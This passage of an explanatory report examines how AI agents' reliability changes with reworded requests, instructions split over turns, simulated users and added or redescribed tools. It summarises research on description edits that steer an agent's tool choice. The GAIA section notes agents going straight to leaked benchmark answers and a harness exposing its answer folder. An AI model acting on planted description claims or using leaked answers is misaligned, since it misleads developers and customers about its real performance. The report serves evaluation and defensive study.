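However, the faults may have been milder than they sound. The researchers triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in their pseudocode the software around the tool tries up to three times to recover before the agent sees an error. The chance of recovery is 30% on the first try, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the agent saw errors on only about 2% of calls. The format changes were also modest. One renamed `reservation_id` to `reservationId`, and the agent saw the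 new name in the tool's description. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that faults and changed tools are less dangerous than informal language.

The scores for faults and format changes help rule out chance as the explanation for the wording results. All three scores are ratios capped at 1, so run-to-run variation would pull the average slightly below 1 even for an agent unaffected by wording. Faults and format changes average 0.97 and 0.95, but rewording averages 0.86. The cap and ordinary run-to-run variation alone can't explain an average that low.

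### Why rewording cost more on GAIA

Wording affected agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows prompt robustness from 0.66 to 1.00, with an average of 0.82, while the average on τ-bench was about 0.90. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that small misunderstandings matter less in the airline tasks because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense for any booking request. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and base every later step on what it finds.

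That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in who reads the reworded text. GAIA's agents receive the reworded question directly. In τ-bench, only the simulated customer reads the reworded instruction. It then writes its own messages to the agent, which may restore some of the clarity that the rewording removed.

GAIA also grades the final answer by near-exact match. If a rewording makes the required form of the answer less clear, such as its unit, an agent can find the right fact and still fail. This would be a milder version of the "Miami, FL" problem.

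Scores may also drop because agents have seen the original questions before. Copies of GAIA's questions and answers are available online, and Princeton researchers found many cases in which agents went straight to one. The researchers have since blocked the common copies, but models may also have seen the questions in training. An agent that recognises a question in its original wording could fail to recognise it when reworded. Part of the drop on GAIA might then reflect inflated scores on the originals. Rewording a new user's question would not cause that part of the drop, because the agent would never have seen the question in any form. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes.

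### Do newer models cope better?

Rabanser and colleagues report that the latest models have generally improved modestly. The trend is easier to see in three pairs, each matching an older model with a newer one from the same company. The Google scores come from Princeton's *Provider* page, and the OpenAI scores on the airline tasks come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

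| Model | Release | Prompt robustness on GAIA | Prompt robustness on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The newer model scored higher in every comparison. GPT-5.5 lost nothing on the reworded airline tasks, and it completed 79.5% of the originals, compared with 60.3% for GPT-5.2. But a higher score didn't always mean fewer failures due to wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly better ratio on GAIA than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also solved far more questions, so rewording lowered its success rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the older model.

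The airline scores are also imprecise, because each of the 26 tasks is worth almost 4 percentage points. The rise from 0.79 to 0.84 between the two Gemini Pro models is a difference of about one task. The scores also depend on which tasks are used. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on the 26 verified tasks and 0.92 on the original 50.

A weak agent can also score high on prompt robustness, because it has few successes to lose when requests are reworded. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, this March 2024 model has a perfect prompt robustness of 1.00 on the airline tasks but completes only 20.5% of them. On GAIA, where it answered 12.9% of the questions, the same model scored 0.66, the lowest of the 15. Developers should therefore read prompt robustness together with the success rate on the original requests, and give it little weight for weak models.

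### What machine-written rewordings miss

Using a language model to reword requests takes little effort and gives every agent the same test, but the rewordings may not keep the original meaning. Although GPT-4o was instructed to preserve all the original information, the paper's examples show that it didn't always do so. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version opens with "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks for the population of Paris. The new version is easier because the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

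Another rewording changes the task in a way that could affect a booking. The original customer wants a flight from New York to Seattle and says, "I'll have 3 checked bags." The reworded customer has "a few bags with me---three total" and never mentions checking them. An airline agent has to know how many bags the customer will check to charge the right amount. An agent that asked, or assumed that one bag would go in the cabin, would be responding sensibly to the reworded request but could still miss the benchmark's expected end state. This example comes from the strong level of rewording, which the main results don't use, but the same model also wrote the rewordings they do use.

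A rewording that gives away part of the answer can hide an agent's sensitivity to wording, and one that drops a detail can exaggerate it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an automatic filter that removed leftover formatting and very short texts, but they don't mention people checking that the meaning stayed the same. One person could read all 130 rewordings for the airline tasks in an afternoon.

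Even perfect rewordings would cover only part of how people write. Each of GPT-4o's rewordings started from a complete request and was meant to keep every fact in it. Real users leave facts out, as Kim and colleagues found with programmers, and people with the same need often ask for slightly different things. GPT-4o also wrote all the rewordings by imitating hurried typing, so they may repeat the same few abbreviations. An agent that copes with "pls" and "w/" may still struggle with a customer who is writing in a second language or dictating to a phone, which the Princeton scores don't measure.

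### One harness for each benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that others could produce quite different results. The experiments by Gong and colleagues suggest the same, because the instructions around a request determined how strongly its wording affected the decision to call a tool. A harness might also reduce the effect of wording. For example, if it made the airline agent restate the booking, the new date and the number of bags before changing anything, the customer could correct a misreading. A benchmark run without that step would overstate the risk for an airline that uses it.

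Problems in a harness can also distort the scores. While preparing the final version of the study, the Princeton team found that the GAIA harness had stored the correct answers in a folder that the agent could open. A missing software component had also made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The team fixed both problems, but either could have affected the ratio by hiding the effect of wording, because an agent that can read the answer will succeed however the task is worded, and one that can't open the file will always fail. The team plans to extend the evaluation to more widely used harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

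## What happens when a request is vague or arrives in pieces?

Whether a request is complete depends on the customer's account as well as the wording. Suppose a customer writes "fri flight to sat pls" to an airline agent. If the customer has one flight booked on Friday, the message is just a rewording of a longer request, and the agent should handle both the same way. If the customer has two flights that Friday, the message is underspecified, because several outcomes are reasonable and the wording doesn't settle which one the customer wants.

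The agent should first use its tools to look for the missing information, since one of the two flights may already have left. If both are still to come, it should ask, because moving the wrong flight could be expensive to undo. It can assume a default when there is an obvious one and a mistake would be easy to fix. A customer who doesn't mention a cabin class probably wants to keep the current one, and the agent can state this when it asks for confirmation. If the request isn't allowed whatever the customer answers, as with a change to a basic economy ticket, the agent should refuse before asking which Saturday flight the customer prefers.

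### Splitting one instruction over several messages

People often start with a rough request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this by splitting complete benchmark instructions into pieces. One instruction asked for tool calls that would play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. The split version opened with a request for a 35-minute playlist, then gave the artists and the minutes for each one message at a time.

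GPT-4o proposed how to split each instruction into pieces and checked the splits, which the researchers then reviewed and edited. The first piece always gave the overall aim. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per message and chose the one that best fitted the conversation, so the model being tested could get the answer to a relevant question. The 600 instructions covered six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, tool calls, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, a single message listing all the pieces, and the pieces spread over several messages.

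Scores for the single list averaged 95.1% of the scores for the originals, so the new phrasing did little harm. When the pieces came in separate messages, scores were on average 39% lower than for the originals. The tool-calling requests came from the same Berkeley leaderboard that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor used. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8% to 36.3% and GPT-4.1 from 94.7% to 62.9%. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the split form. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that a model could answer after every message and received credit for its best answer.

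In a smaller test with 31 instructions, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts, using the ten scores each model received on each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly how well the model does in its best runs. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between its good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points on a scale of 100.

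These measures are coarse for pass-or-fail tasks, which made up four of the six kinds. A model that passes eight of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that passes only two. The small loss of aptitude therefore means only that the models could still complete most of the split tasks at least occasionally.

Laban and colleagues trace the failures to models answering too early. The models guessed the missing details, wrote a full solution and then relied on it even after the user had supplied different details. Setting the temperature to zero helped little, leaving about 30 points of unreliability. Restating the whole request in a final message helped more, although in a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last. On four of the tasks, the restatement raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when the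 model had the complete instruction from the start.

The experiment could overstate the problem for deployed agents, because few customers give one fact per message, and nobody told the models that more information was coming or encouraged them to ask for it. It could also understate the problem, because every simulated user eventually supplied all the necessary facts and never changed their mind. The models also only wrote answers, so a bad early guess did no damage, whereas an agent that acts on its guess may already have cancelled the Friday flight.

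### Have newer models improved?

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. But the 33% is measured against giving the model all the pieces in a single list, while the 39% was measured against the original instructions. Measured against the list, the earlier drop would have been about 36%, so the improvement may be only half as large.

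Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the test on five models in September, and all five still did worse when the instructions were split. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Within the newer test, Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, so the effect has shrunk but is still large. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same kind of loss beyond these six tasks, on questions that require several facts, whether or not the model can search for documents.

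Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause part of the loss. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls and fell by 13.3 on Python code, with an average gain of 2.7 points over all tasks. A premature tool call seems to cause later errors, while an early draft of a program is often worth keeping. Deleting an agent's earlier replies is therefore a poor general remedy. In a real booking, it could also remove the record of what the agent had promised the customer.

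### What makes a computer-use agent succeed repeatedly?

Laban and colleagues measured variation in written answers, while Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Their tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark that checks whether the agent has left the computer in the right state. They changed one possible source of unreliability at a time and ran each task three times. The percentages below are pass^3, the share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs.

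They first studied randomness in three small open models. In one condition, they removed the randomness from sampling and batching. In another, they also had the agent write a plan once and follow it in every run.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Deterministic output | Deterministic output and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
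| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Deterministic output helped two of the models and hurt the third, but it made none of them consistent. Under this setting, Qwen completed 29.3% of its individual runs but only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. Since the same input now produced the same output, the remaining differences presumably came from the computer, such as a window opening slightly later. The fixed plan helped Qwen recover but erased most of UI-TARS's gain. The agent wrote this plan after seeing only the instruction and the first screenshot, so it could follow a bad plan in all three runs.

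The remaining tests used larger models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made harmless cosmetic changes to the environment in two of the three runs. Separately, they rewrote the instructions to state what a successful result required. They also let agents retry a failed task up to five times, either telling them only that it had failed or giving them an explanation from a simulated user.

| Model | Original task | Cosmetic changes | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
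|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Cosmetic changes lowered repeated success by up to 5.5 points, but only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Clearer instructions helped all three models. GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt at a clear instruction than with several attempts at a vague one. Kimi gained little from clearer instructions but a great deal from retries that came with an explanation.

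These gains show how much missing information can matter, but an airline should not expect to match them. The researchers took the clarifications from the script that grades the task, so some of the improvement comes from telling the agent what the grader will check. The simulated user that explained failures also had access to the grading results, which a real customer would not have.

Plans based on earlier runs gave mixed results. Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers drew up a plan for each task and revised it once. Repeated success rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude. This method also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded.

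### Do simulated users behave like people?

Many tests of vague requests depend on a simulated user, which decides what to reveal and how to respond when the agent makes a mistake. If the simulated user is clearer or more patient than real users, the test will overstate the agent's success rate.

*MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that simply telling a model to act as a user tends to produce wordy, unrealistic messages. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how simulated users differ from human ones on τ-bench. In their study, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people per task, and 31 models played the same roles. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

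When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. People were more likely to complain, for instance that a fee was ridiculous, while GPT-4o more often proposed an alternative. Simulated customers also tended to give more specific information. A typical person might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated customer gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. An agent serving the simulated customer therefore avoids the missing details that caused so much trouble in the experiment by Laban and colleagues.

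The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, so a developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would overestimate success by about 14 percentage points. It completed fewer with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than with humans. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the script, so a simulator that produces a lower success rate isn't necessarily more realistic.

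*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) shows, in its review of earlier work, that behaving like a person and predicting the agent's success are separate qualities. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged, over the groups, the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. GPT-4o had the smallest difference of the models in their main results, 9.6 points, even though its style was among the least human. Different groups of people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure, so GPT-4o predicted the success rates almost as well as another group of people would have.

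### Which people do simulated users resemble?

An average can still hide large errors for some customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose tasks whose success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%.

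| Customers in the United States | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |
| The first group, aged 55 and over | 52.1% |
| The second group, aged 55 and over | 33.4% |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among older participants, although the smallest group had only 22 people. Participants reported their own race and dialect, so the comparison can't show which features of their messages caused the gap. Among people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the agent succeeded 43.5% to 46.2% of the time, and the differences between countries weren't statistically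 significant.

Tests with simulated users also seemed to underestimate the agent's success on the hardest tasks. The agent had failed these in all five simulated runs but completed 30.8% of them with customers in the United States. Part of this difference is probably chance, because the agent may have failed some of these tasks every time through bad luck.

Human participants aren't a perfect standard either. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with humans, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the participants will have been vague or impatient, as real customers are. Others may have misread or skipped part of the script, which wouldn't happen with a customer returning their own purchase. Both studies relied on role-play, so agents could succeed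 less often with these participants than with real customers.

### When simulated users are worth using

The main argument for simulated users is that they are cheaper and faster than people. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents each. Seshadri and colleagues expected their participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. At that pace, people would need about 30,000 hours for 200,000 conversations. An evaluator who wants ten runs of every task, for every wording and every new version of an agent, has little alternative to simulation.

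Simulated users also make a test easier to repeat, since each agent can face the same customer with the same instructions. This works only if the evaluator keeps using the same model as the customer. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised an unchanged agent's measured success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Providers also withdraw old models, so a test may not be repeatable for long.

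Making the simulated customer more realistic has proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated customer's habits became more like those of people, but the error in predicted success rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a prompt that limited politeness, which narrowed the gap for some of the groups that simulation had represented worst. Researchers can now check such attempts against human conversations. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) uses 483 conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected.

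Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain. Evaluators should report whether the agents still rank in the same order, because an error that favours certain agents could change the ranking, while one that affects all agents equally would not. Both studies held the agent fixed in their main comparisons with people, so they can't show which kind of error simulated users produce.

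## What happens when tools are added or described differently?

An airline's AI agent that handles every wording of a rebooking request may still fail after the airline connects a hotel partner's tools. The request and the airline's own tools haven't changed, but the model's input now includes descriptions of the hotel tools.

### How an agent chooses a tool

The only information a model gets about a tool is the tool's entry, which is the name, description and parameters that the harness places in the model's context (all the text available to the model at that point). The entry does not include the tool's code. For tools from an MCP server, the harness usually joins the server's name to the tool's, so the name in the entry might be `airline_search_flights`. The entries for other tools are in the same context, so they can also affect which tool the model chooses.

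Providers describe the same function in many ways. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found 169 email tools named `send_email` in a large collection of MCP tools, with 78 different sets of parameters. To test whether such differences affect which tool a model chooses, they gave five models a request and two to five tools that could all fulfil it. The tools differed in only one respect: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameters. Each tool appeared equally often in each position on the list.

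The parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. When one email tool called its address field `to` and the other called it `recipient_id`, the models chose the second tool 1% to 10% of the time. When the second tool used `receiver` instead, they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. Li, Qiao and Gao think `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, whereas the requests gave email addresses. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the difference.

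Models also chose a tool more often when its description explained the parameters, but tool names rarely affected the choice. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, each of the five models picked whichever was listed first in at least 92% of trials.

A clear requirement in the request could override the order. When the user wanted to copy in a second recipient and only one tool had a `cc` field, every model chose that tool every time. But when the same tool also used `recipient_id`, three models chose it only 53% to 67% of the time, even though the other tool couldn't do what the user asked. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so agents that reason before acting might make fewer of these mistakes.

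### Why adding a tool can mean several different tests

Adding an irrelevant tool, such as a currency converter for the airline agent, tests whether the agent gets distracted. The right choice is still obvious, and the agent only has to ignore the extra tool.

Adding a near-duplicate tool tests whether the agent can tell similar tools apart. An agent makes a mistake if it looks for flights with the hotel partner's `search` tool, which finds rooms. But if a second provider's tool books the same flights on the same terms, either choice is correct, and a benchmark that accepts only one will wrongly count the other as a failure.

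With a hundred extra tools, the model has to search a much longer text for the right one. Some of the extra tools will probably also resemble the right one, so a test that adds them measures the effects of length and similarity together.

Removing a tool that the task needs changes the correct result. The agent should find another permitted way to do the task or tell the customer that it can't. For example, if a customer asks to move a flight from Friday to Saturday, an agent that can book flights but not cancel them might buy the Saturday ticket and leave the customer paying for both.

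### Adding a few related tools

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested near-duplicate tools with the same 200 requests they had used to study rewording. The original toolsets averaged 2.7 tools, mostly unrelated to one another. In a large deployment, however, a search step often selects the tools most relevant to a request, so the model sees several similar ones.

To imitate this, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write requests related to the original but asking for something else. A second model, CodeLlama 13B, wrote a tool definition for each new request. A filter then removed any tool whose definition was too similar to the original. For a request about the most points a player had scored in a single NBA game, the new tools covered career points and historical records. The average toolset grew to 5.6 tools, while the original request and its correct tool call stayed the same.

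| Model | Original toolset | Expanded toolset | Drop in points | Errors with the wrong tool | Errors with wrong argument values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 96.5% | 1.0 | 29% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 95.0% | 1.5 | 56% | 44% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 88.5% | 2.0 | 27% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 89.0% | 2.5 | 29% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 92.5% | 4.0 | 45% | 45% |
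| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 90.5% | 4.0 | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 87.0% | 5.5 | 42% | 32% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 87.0% | 7.5 | 50% | 23% |

The table leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku because its scores in the paper are identical to GPT-4o mini's, which suggests a copying error. Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores on reworded requests are therefore doubtful too.

Adding related tools reduced these models' success less than rewording the requests did. The four least affected models completed only two to five fewer of the 200 requests, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could produce. Some models also succeeded on requests they had failed with the original toolset. But all eight models did worse overall, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

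The extra tools led models to choose the wrong tool and, often, to choose the right tool but give it the wrong values. Llama 3.3 most often made the wrong number of calls, typically two instead of one, and some errors by GPT-4o mini and o1-mini were malformed calls. These error percentages are based on few cases. Qwen's 29% and 71%, for example, could come from two errors of one kind and five of the other.

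The grading may also exaggerate the harm. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one agent requested the whole league table instead of using the tool that looks up a single club. The benchmark counted this as a failure, but the agent could have found the answer by reading the table.

### From fifteen tools to several thousand

A single MCP server can offer from 10 to more than 100 tools, according to *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), and developers often connect several servers. Li, Song and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026). Many of them work at Alibaba Cloud, and the paper presents the company's own system for connecting agents to tools.

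On ToolBench, a public benchmark, the model Qwen3.6-plus chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. With 752 or more of Alibaba's own tools, the list no longer fit in the model's context. In another of the team's tests, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the toolset grew. Long lists are also slow and expensive to process. Choosing among 372 tools took an average of 56 seconds and 506,000 tokens.

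The number of tools alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. Granite lost 7.5 points when Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added about three related tools, while Qwen lost roughly twice that on ToolBench with 625 more tools. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed.

The usual remedy is to search the tools first and show the model only the best matches. Some search methods compare the meaning of the request with that of each tool's description, others look for matching words, and Alibaba's system does both. The team compared it with two earlier methods on 3,616 of the company's tools. Each method passed 15 tools to the model. The last column below is the second column divided by the first, which gives how often the model chose correctly when the right tool was on the list.

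| Search method | Right tool on the list | Right tool chosen | Chosen when on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's system (meaning and words) | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
| RAG-MCP (meaning only) | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| ToolLLM (search model trained on ToolBench) | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

With Alibaba's system, the search missed the right tool for only 1.8% of requests, but the model then chose wrongly for another 16.6%. A likely reason is that the search selects the 15 tools that best match the request, so the model has to choose among near-duplicates. The other two methods have higher figures in the last column, probably because they find the right tool mainly when the request is easy, so those figures aren't evidence that they help the model choose.

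ToolLLM's search was almost perfect on ToolBench, the benchmark it was trained on, but much worse on Alibaba's tools. A developer should therefore test a search method on the tools the agent will actually use. The same applies to Alibaba's system, because its developers ran the comparison on their own tools.

A high hit rate can also be misleading when there are few tools to search. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) gives an example with 58 tools, about four of which are useful for a typical task. Fifteen tools picked at random would include at least one useful tool 71% of the time. Fifteen picked at random from 3,616 would include a particular tool only 0.4% of the time, so Alibaba's 98.2% required a good search. Showing the model a longer list raises the hit rate but makes the choice harder. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports that accuracy was 10 to 16 points lower when a model saw 100 items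 instead of 10, even though the right one was almost always among them.

### When the needed tool is missing

A model can't call a tool that the search has left out. This matters most for tasks that need several tools, because users usually describe the result they want and not the steps. Someone who asks Alibaba's agent for a load balancer, which spreads traffic over several servers, may first need a virtual network. The request doesn't mention a network, so the search may return the load balancer tool without the network tools.

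With 3,616 tools, an ordinary search returned all the prerequisite tools for only 24.5% of requests. Letting the model search again for what was missing raised this to 56.1%, but it never found the complete set for tasks with long chains of prerequisites. Working out in advance which tools depend on which others, and adding the prerequisites automatically, raised the figure to 100%. An airline could do the same for the tools that check a fare, cancel a booking and issue a refund.

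When the system searches for tools first, the user's wording also determines which tools the model sees. Some of Alibaba's customers send only an identifier, such as the code of a rented server. On one set of real requests, the search listed the right tool 80.8% of the time. This rose to 99.7% after the team added rules for recognising what kind of thing each identifier referred to. An airline customer who types only "K7Q2XM" could cause the same problem.

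Li, Song and colleagues counted which tools the search returned, but didn't measure what the agent did when the search missed a tool it needed. The agent might have stopped and explained the problem, or used the closest substitute and changed something it shouldn't have. An evaluator can test this by removing a tool the task needs, checking the end state and counting an honest refusal as a success.

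### Changing only the description

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a description can affect an agent's choice between two tools that do the same thing. They took 258 requests from the Berkeley benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and gave the model two copies of that tool. One copy kept the original description, and the other had an edited one. The copies had the same parameters, and their names differed only in a final 1 or 2.

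A tool's position on the list greatly affected how often GPT-4.1 used it. When both descriptions were the same, the model correctly used the first tool for 80.2% of requests and the second for 13.6%. The researchers therefore ran every request twice, once with the edited tool first and once with it second. Both tools got the same benefit from being first, so any difference in use larger than ordinary run-to-run variation must come from the description.

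The table shows how many times the model correctly used the edited tool for each correct use of the original.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| More length | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Claim to be the most effective tool, with advice to use it whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
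| Several of these edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

With the combined edits, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool for 75.6% of requests and the original for 6.2%. It made a correct call for 80.6% of requests overall, compared with 81.0% when the two descriptions were identical, so an evaluator who looked only at the success rate would have missed the shift to the edited tool.

Such a shift can matter to customers and developers even if both tools work, because one provider may charge more, respond more slowly or keep more personal data. A model may also call both tools, which is harmless when looking up the weather but harmful when booking a flight. In a larger set of tests, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool with the maintenance claim 87.7% of the time and the original 20.6% of the time. These add up to more than 100%, so it must have used both in at least 8% of cases.

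A provider can cause this unintentionally. Ordinary marketing language in a new description could move an airline's bookings from one supplier to another without any change to the agent. Kraishan found that many servers in the MCP registry change what they advertise without changing their identifiers, so the developer might not notice.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old models. The more recent experiment by Li, Qiao and Gao confirms that descriptions still influence tool choice, but it tested explanations of the parameters, not promotional claims. Parameters usually had a larger effect than descriptions, which casts doubt on the argument in *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) that description quality is the main factor in choosing between equivalent servers.

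Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording can solve the problem, because a tool's description need not reflect what the tool does. They suggest giving agents a record of how each tool has performed, kept by a trusted third party or shared among agents. A developer can take simpler steps now, such as offering only one tool for each function or showing the model only descriptions that the developer has reviewed, rather than whatever the provider currently publishes.

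### Hiding tool names during training

A model may rely too much on a tool's name and ignore its description. Hammer, a family of small models that Lin and colleagues designed to run on users' own devices, is trained to avoid this. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, explain that its developers were responding to models' sensitivity to naming conventions and distracting functions. Some training examples replace the function names with meaningless strings, so the model has to use the descriptions to choose. The training also includes irrelevant functions, to teach the model not to call a tool just because one is available.

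This should help when a provider uses an odd or misleading name, but it can't help when the description is misleading, and it could make things worse by teaching the model to depend even more on descriptions. Faghih and colleagues tested ten models, including Hammer2.1-7B, and report that claims of effectiveness in descriptions were highly effective on all of them. Names may also be less of a problem than descriptions for larger models, since they had little effect on the five that Li, Qiao and Gao tested.

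### Choosing tools in ordinary language

Most agents have to write their tool calls in a strict format such as JSON, with fixed punctuation and field names. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, suspected that this requirement interferes with the model's choice of tool. In their method, the model writes "YES" or "NO" next to every tool in a list. A simple program reads the answers and runs the selected tools, and a separate step then writes the reply to the user.

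They compared this method with ordinary structured calls on ten models. The tests used 32 invented messages to a concert venue and a mental health service, each with a fixed set of correct tools. For example, a customer who asked where to buy balcony tickets and whether an earlier order had gone through needed two tools. Each model answered every message five times with each method, and an answer counted as correct only if it selected exactly the correct tools. Average accuracy was 69.1% with structured calls and 87.5% with natural language.

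The researchers also had GPT-5-nano rewrite the instructions and tool descriptions but left the users' messages unchanged. Accuracy on the altered text was 69.9% with structured calls and 85.3% with natural language. These figures compare the two methods on the same altered text, so they don't show that natural language repaired damage done by the rewriting. That damage can be measured only by comparing each method with its own results on the original text. Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, ran the same comparison on 14 models.

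| Study and method | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, structured calls | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| Johnson and colleagues, natural language | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| Somma and colleagues, structured calls | 46.1% | 48.8% |
| Somma and colleagues, natural language | 62.4% | 62.2% |

On average, changing the descriptions didn't make structured calling less accurate in either study, but it did make natural language less accurate in the first. These results give no reason to think that natural language protects an agent from changed descriptions, although it was more accurate with both versions of the text. Some individual requests could still have gone from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right, which the averages wouldn't show.

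One altered prompt for structured calls mistakenly described the tool for recalling an earlier conversation as one for questions about the venue's website. Accuracy with structured calls still held up, perhaps because the tool's name made its purpose clear.

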